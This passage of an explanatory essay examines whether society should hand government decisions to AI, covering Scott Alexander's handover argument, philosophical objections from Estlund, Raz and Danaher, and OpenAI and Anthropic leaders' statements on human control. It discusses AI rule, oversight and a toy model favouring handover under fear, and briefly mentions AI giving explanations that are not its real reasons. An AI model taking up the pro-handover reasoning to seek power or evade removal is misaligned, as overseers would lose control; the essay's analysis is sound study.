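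She could keep her share by spending nothing, but that would defeat the purpose of having the money. A government could also give every citizen a growing stake in the companies, much as Norway's fund holds wealth for Norwegians. That would work as long as the government kept its promise, but people with little leverage would struggle to enforce it.

### Whether people would stop it in time

The process is slow enough to notice, and people have passed laws against slow harms before. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could require human approval for critical decisions, limit what AI may own, and tax the income from AI to pay for human participation. They consider such measures mostly stopgaps and write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the whole process. Mowshowitz asks how people who cannot agree to pause the development of AI could agree to limit its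 use. His comparison is weaker than it sounds, because governments often find it easier to restrict the use of a product than research into it, and many countries let scientists study drugs that nobody may sell.

The history of the welfare state is less encouraging than it first appears. Industrialisation destroyed old ways of life, and governments in every advanced economy eventually responded with pensions, public education and unemployment insurance. Carvalho argues that they did so to head off socialist revolutions. Workers could then stop the factories, and rulers could not be sure that soldiers from the same families would fire on them. A reform movement has much better prospects when a strike would cause the state heavy losses than when it would cause small ones. People may well be able to legislate, but they have more leverage now than they would have later, and prosperity might keep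 them from feeling any need to use it.

A country that did act could also fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies might end up in the states whose people have the least influence. They cite political scientists who found that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

Competition puts more pressure on companies than on countries to drop human oversight. If a company's profit margin is 3 percent and human approval adds 5 percent to its costs, it will lose money until it drops the approval or closes. If oversight reduced a country's annual growth from 4 to 3 percent, after twenty years the country would be about 18 percent poorer than it could have been, but still 81 percent richer than at the start. Rich countries already accept costs of this kind for long holidays and clean rivers, and this has not led their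 neighbours to conquer them. A government can also protect its companies by applying the same rule to all of them and to imports, although companies that sell abroad would still be at a disadvantage there.

Armies have less room than economies to keep people in control. If one side needs a person to approve every shot and the other does not, the slower side may lose the war before it can reconsider the rule. Two rivals might both prefer to keep soldiers in command, but each would need to verify that the other was doing so, and it is hard to tell from outside whether a person or a program gave the order to fire. If they cannot verify it, each has a reason to drop the rule first, and once it does, its soldiers lose the chance to refuse to fire.

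## Whether society should hand decisions to AI

Some people defend handing decisions to AI because they think it could govern so well that people would be better off deliberately giving it control, even if no rival forced them to. Their reason differs from that of an army that stops asking soldiers before it fires, which may do so only because it fears the enemy.

Scott Alexander defends this view in his October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*. He distinguishes it from successionism, the belief that AI should replace people as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the first part of a newsletter series, almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism, whereas Alexander finds handover plausible. A handoverist still puts people first but thinks that putting AI in control may serve them best. Teslo cites one successionist, the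 essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who calls humans a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system.

### The argument in four steps

Alexander's case for handover runs roughly as follows:

1. The state provides services, such as keeping order and coordinating people.
2. People may automate a service once machines do it better.
3. A well-aligned AI, meaning one whose aims match human interests, would provide the state's services better.
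4. So people may automate governing.

Many people already accept the second step for other services. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, says that supporters of handing decisions to AI cite self-driving cars. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If machines cut that by four fifths, anyone who insisted on human drivers would have to justify 32,000 deaths a year. Supporters argue that once AI has been shown to prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical.

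The comparison with self-driving cars supports handing government decisions to AI less than it seems to. The passenger still chooses where to go, and everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, but a government often has to choose goals for people who want different things.

### Five arrangements and a ten-year delay

Alexander considers five arrangements, ranging from limited guardianship to full discretion. He calls them Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God.

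The first name recalls the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of the secular republic founded by Mustafa Kemal Atatürk. Between 1960 and 1997 it forced out four elected governments, and each time civilians eventually governed again. An AI modeled on it would leave everyday politics to people and intervene only when it judged the constitution to be in danger. The second name suggests an AI at the head of government, and the third an assembly of benevolent AIs. In political theory, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and does little else. In the last arrangement, people would ask a godlike AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo thinks Alexander prefers this arrangement, provided that people have first satisfied themselves that the AI is fully aligned.

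How much an AI decides is separate from whether people can dismiss it. An AI president with wide powers might still face an election every four years, and an AI night watchman with one narrow duty might be impossible to remove. The Turkish army had a fairly narrow role, but it decided for itself when the republic was in danger, and voters could do nothing about it.

Teslo calls *AI 2040* the most concrete account of handover so far. The AI Futures Project, which also produced the forecast *AI 2027*, published it in July 2026 as a recommendation. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040, which allows ten more years of preparation before any transfer of power to it. Governments negotiate severe limits on AI progress and robot production. Even so, the average person becomes about 200 times richer during the 2030s,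 partly through a payment called the Citizen's Dividend.

That would take growth of about 70 percent a year, far above the 13 percent in the fastest of Jones's scenarios, so the plan assumes that most bottlenecks in the economy will be overcome quickly. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement objected that the plan seems to assume political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of AI by 2028, and that it leaves out the possibility of the American government taking over the AI companies. That possibility matters for handover because whoever controls an AI when it is given authority can shape how it uses that authority.

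### Self-government and consent

Teslo's objections apply to the first step of Alexander's argument. She fears that people would become "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer direct, and she finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there or where most of humanity would consent to it. If she is right, the state not only provides services but also lets people decide together what kind of society to live in, and they could lose that ability even if every service improved.

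People have sometimes chosen self-government over better administration. In the late 1940s Kwame Nkrumah's newspaper in the Gold Coast, now Ghana, took the motto "We prefer self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity". The danger proved real when Nkrumah made Ghana a one-party state in 1964, but hardly anyone there has since proposed returning to British rule.

Still, self-government does not outweigh every other good. Suppose a badly governed country has a million births a year, and 100 of every 1,000 children die before age five. If an AI government could reduce that to 5, it would save 95,000 children a year. Their parents might reasonably care more about that than about who governs, and if they live under a dictator, they have little self-government to lose. The objection is therefore strongest in well-run democracies, where the gain from better government is probably smallest.

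People could agree to hand decisions to AI by voting for it. Half of the people alive today are younger than about 31. If that stays true, about 31 years after a world referendum, half of the people living under its result will have been born since the vote. Old laws also govern people born after they were passed, but a later parliament can repeal them. Consent is therefore a much better justification for a reversible handover than for a permanent one.

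Somebody also has to judge whether the AI is safe. Alexander's condition, as Teslo quotes it, is that we determine "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is aligned. She doubts anyone could determine this. Even if someone could, "we" might mean eight billion people, two governments or the staff of one company.

### Expertise and the right to rule

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz gave a more careful version of the idea that authority is a service. In his view, an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgment. A patient who wants to recover does better by following the pharmacist's instructions than by guessing the dose. A good enough AI government might pass this test even if nobody had consented to it.

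But Raz added the condition that deciding well must matter more than deciding for oneself. A matchmaker might choose better spouses than people choose for themselves, but that would not entitle her to marry them off. Whether society should hand over a public decision then depends on whether it is more like choosing a dose of medicine or choosing a spouse. Setting interest rates seems closer to the first, and deciding whether to go to war seems closer to the second, at least for the people who would have to fight.

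Democracies have already acted on something like this distinction. In 1997 the British government gave the Bank of England the power to set interest rates. The government still sets the inflation target, and Parliament can take the power back. An AI could hold a similar position, with elected politicians choosing the goal and keeping the right to remove the AI. That would transfer real authority to the AI, but far less than asking it to arrange the world.

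In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the American political philosopher David Estlund argued that knowing better than others does not entitle someone to rule them. Defenders of rule by the wise have long argued that some political decisions are better than others, that some people know better which these are, and that those people should therefore rule. Estlund accepted the first two claims, at least for the sake of argument, but denied that the third follows. His answer to the would-be ruler was "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that a man should stop smoking, but that does not give her the right to search his house for cigarettes.

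Estlund held that nobody may rule other people on grounds those people could reasonably reject. People can reasonably disagree about who is wise, so being wise does not give any group of experts the right to rule. If one villager trusts the priest and another trusts the agronomist, neither has to accept the other's choice of ruler.

Someone who favors handing decisions to AI could reply that AI may change this. If a machine's public forecasts had been right far more often than anyone else's, over thousands of cases, it might become unreasonable to deny that its judgment was best. This reply works well for forecasts, such as whether a new tariff will reduce illness, but less well for choices between the interests of farmers and townspeople, because there is no record of correct answers to check.

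Estlund's question also applies to human rulers, who are often not experts. A president can answer that she won an election and could lose the next one. An AI could give the same answer if people had elected it and could vote it out. His objection rules out giving power to an AI merely because it is clever, but not every arrangement in which an AI holds office.

### Rule by systems that people cannot follow

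John Danaher, an Irish philosopher and legal scholar, built on Estlund's reasoning in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). Algocracy is his name for government in which computer algorithms structure and limit people's part in public decisions. Danaher worried most about opacity, which he thought could undermine the legitimacy of a decision even when the result is good. He argued that people affected by a decision should be able to understand how it was made and object to it, which they cannot do if the reasoning is beyond them.

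Suppose a city raises its water charge. Today a resident can read the minutes, question her councillor and take the city to court. If an AI sets the charge by weighing millions of factors, a court may be able to tell her only that the system usually does well. Danaher considered several remedies, including human review and ways of improving people's understanding, but doubted that these remedies could keep up as the systems became more complex.

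People outside philosophy now have similar worries. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose greatest fear is that within 5, 10 or 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics and science. This could happen even if no parliament were abolished.

Citizens cannot follow everything in a central bank's economic models, but independent economists can, and they publish their disagreements. If an AI became much more intelligent than every human expert, nobody outside could check its decisions in this way, except perhaps another AI.

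Danaher wrote before chatbots could discuss their decisions in plain language. The resident could now ask the system why her charge went up and keep asking until she understood. But the explanation it gave might not be the real reason, and people who talk to a persuasive AI mostly cannot tell which of its claims are false. An auditor could check some explanations by changing the data and running the system again. For example, if the system said it had raised the charge to pay for repairs, the auditor could remove the repairs from the data. If the charge stayed the same, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. This check would not help the resident if the explanation was true but too complicated for anybody to judge.

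### What handing over would add to good advice

The third step of the argument, that a well-aligned AI would govern better, sounds almost true by definition. But it supports handing decisions to AI only if people must give the AI authority to get the benefit. If a minister could get the same result by asking the AI for a plan, there would be no reason to replace the minister.

| Why government fails | Would good advice be enough? | What giving AI authority would add |
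|---|---|---|
| Nobody in charge knows a solution | Usually, if officials act on it | Little |
| Organised losers block it | Often not | The power to overrule them |
| One side cannot trust the other's promise | Often not | A ruler that might keep promises for longer than a council |
| People want different things | No | A decision, but not agreement |
| Nobody has the job of acting | No | Little, since software can do routine work without governing |

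Handing decisions to AI adds the least in the first row, where government fails because it lacks competence. In the second row, the AI would succeed because it could overrule people. A human ruler with a loyal police force could also break up a water mafia. The same authority would let the AI overrule water workers who have a fair complaint about losing their jobs.

Supporters of handing decisions to AI can reply that officials are often the obstacle, because they take bribes or favor their friends. A well-aligned AI would do neither. That is a good reason to let AI handle some of their work, but the benefit comes from honesty rather than intelligence, and we have already assumed the AI is honest by calling it "well-aligned". The argument also supports replacing dishonest officials, but not the elected council that sets their task.

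The third row may be the best case for handing over authority, because a ruler that never changes its mind or loses office could solve some commitment problems. The water workers discussed earlier would give up their jobs for a pension only if it had more than a two in three chance of surviving. If an AI government offered the pension, but the workers saw a 40 percent chance that voters would remove the AI and cancel the pension, they would refuse, because its chance of surviving would be only 60 percent. They could accept if nobody could remove the AI, but then nobody could remove it for governing badly either.

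If people can dismiss an AI, its authority is more legitimate but its promises are less reliable. The city's problem is trust over one payment, so it doesn't need an AI to rule the whole city. It could avoid the worst of this tradeoff by giving the AI permanent control of only the pension fund, as people already do with trustees.

### Ball's silent consensus

In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI, argues that many people in the industry expect machine rule without wanting it. The text began as a lecture at Harvard, and Ball published it on OpenAI's website on 18 November with a note that the views were his own. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he said insiders agree on this future because they "share the intuition that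 it is inevitable", not because they think it good. He told the audience that he despised the idea.

Ball's main evidence against inevitability is that the change has not happened on schedule. He thinks most believers in AI would have predicted much higher unemployment than there is if someone had described today's systems to them five or ten years ago. This is fair evidence about speed but weaker evidence about the eventual outcome, since people would lose most of their leverage only when machines could compete with them at nearly everything. Ball admits that he could be wrong, and said that many basic principles of liberalism might have to go if companies run entirely by AI begin to beat those run by people.

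The claim that AI rule is inevitable is also a poor argument for handing decisions to AI. People have no reason to recommend something that will happen whatever they do, and if it will happen only because everyone expects it, they have a reason to say publicly that they don't want it. Teslo's acquaintance at the AI laboratory, who thought AI rule unavoidable once superintelligence arrives, also said that his greatest fear was everybody dying. He accepted AI rule because of what he thought might happen otherwise.

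### OpenAI's proposed limits

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the gradual handover of society to AI a "terrible idea" at a conference in November. At the end of the month, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, set out an alternative in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They give human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They propose limits that change over time, and want developers to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each one.

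Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason, which is that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond our control if it is "vastly beyond our understanding". This is close to Danaher's worry about opacity and conflicts with Alexander's argument, in which alignment is the main condition for a handover. They also say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future by building it.

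The post refers to perplexity as a way to measure progress. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5.

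This is easy to calculate but hard to relate to human ability. Buck Shlegeris and his co-authors found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next piece of text better than people did, although people were still better at most intellectual work then. A limit on how clever an AI may be also does not limit what people let it decide. A housing office could hand all its decisions to a model well below the limit.

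In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh if somebody independent decides when a limit may rise, but fair if the companies decide, because each could loosen the limit whenever it felt confident in its own safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want the AI labs to agree on the limits, which would at least make it harder for one company to change them alone.

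### Amodei's denial

Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had come to expect, and in many cases to favour, a safe transfer of authority to superintelligent AI. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. More tangible evidence was an old company slide, revealed in litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

Mills also collected remarks by Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first. Amodei also imagined AI systems leading research and giving orders to human scientists. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he suggested that AI might one day distribute resources according to what it judged worth rewarding in people, perhaps using values derived from human ones. But he also said that in many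 cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

In his reply, which Castro quotes, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He compared the issue to the old argument that autocracy is more efficient, and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify sacrificing "legitimacy or self-determination". He also accused Axios of confusing an AI that governs society with one that completes a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

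Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks holds for the cancer drug, because regulators still decide whether to approve it and health services decide who gets it. The distinction is weaker inside a government, where judging one benefit claim is a task, but a system that judges every claim in practice decides who gets benefits. An AI that distributed a country's resources would be doing much of what governments do. To keep governing separate from tasks, people would have to understand enough of the tasks to notice when they added up to a policy.

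Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, says it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Parekh lists Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, as expecting a "handoff", though Brown may expect one without wanting it. But Mowshowitz found Amodei's denial consistent with everything else he knew Amodei had said in public. The closest he found to a contrary statement was the slide, which he dates to 2023 and doubts the company fully approved. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, has also rejected the view that Ball describes.

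The public record therefore supports Amodei's account of his own position, apart from the remark about distributing resources, which he offered only as one possibility. It is weaker evidence about his colleagues' positions. Everyone involved also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic had sold shares to the public only days earlier and the executives criticising its supposed views worked for competitors. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using phrases such as "human control and agency" without changing what they build. The same test applies to his own company, whose products also do more and more work without users' approval.

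### How many people support handover

Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the big laboratories supports some version of handover, and that the share is higher among people in core roles at those laboratories, according to Parekh. Williams considers handover mainstream among effective altruists, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members in AI safety. Ball told Mills that the view was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles.

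None of these is a survey. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay, and the people who talk to a newcomer about the fate of humanity may not be typical. Her estimate also combines people who welcome handover with people who are resigned to it. A useful survey would ask separately what people expect and what they would choose, and whether they mean a system that voters could dismiss. It would also ask which decisions they would hand over, since someone who would let an AI run the electricity grid might strongly object to letting one write the constitution.

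### Whether people have a stable alternative

Mowshowitz thinks that the critics of handover have no plan. He discusses one attempt at a plan by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI. Barak wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI, and by keeping well-aligned systems ahead of badly aligned ones so that the bad ones never become strong enough to endanger the world. Barak himself says the current path would not achieve this. Success would require a limit on how fast AI advances, and Barak has no good method for choosing or enforcing it.

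Parekh prefers billions of AI systems working for eight billion people to one or two that run everything. This would avoid a single machine ruler, but competition among those people could still push them to let their systems act alone. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who writes as roon, saying that it is easy to oppose handing decisions to AI in principle. In roon's view, organisations that bet on machines have done best for decades, so organisations of every kind end up giving more of themselves to the machines.

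The choice depends heavily on how dangerous it would be to refuse. Suppose a successful handover is worth 1, keeping control safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −10. If p is the chance that an AI people believe to be aligned really is, handing over is worth

p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

If keeping control carries no risk, people should hand over only when p is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. Suppose instead that keeping control carries a 20 percent chance of the same catastrophe, perhaps because somebody else builds a badly aligned AI, and that a successful handover would remove this danger. Keeping control is then worth −2, and the threshold falls to about 73 percent. At a 50 percent chance it falls to about 45 percent, so people should hand over even to an AI that is slightly more likely than not to betray them.

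The numbers are invented, but they show how two people who trust AI equally can disagree about handover, and why fear of a catastrophe can lead someone to accept a machine ruler they would otherwise reject. The calculation leaves out the value of governing oneself, which would raise the threshold. It also leaves out trying a limited handover first, which could reveal whether the AI is aligned while people can still take the power back.

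Mowshowitz accepts only one way out, which is not to build superintelligence, and that would require somebody to stop the companies. Teslo told a *New York Times* reporter that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them, because they feel they cannot stop by themselves. A government would first need to know how far the work had gone. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants AI companies to report how much of their own research and development they have automated.
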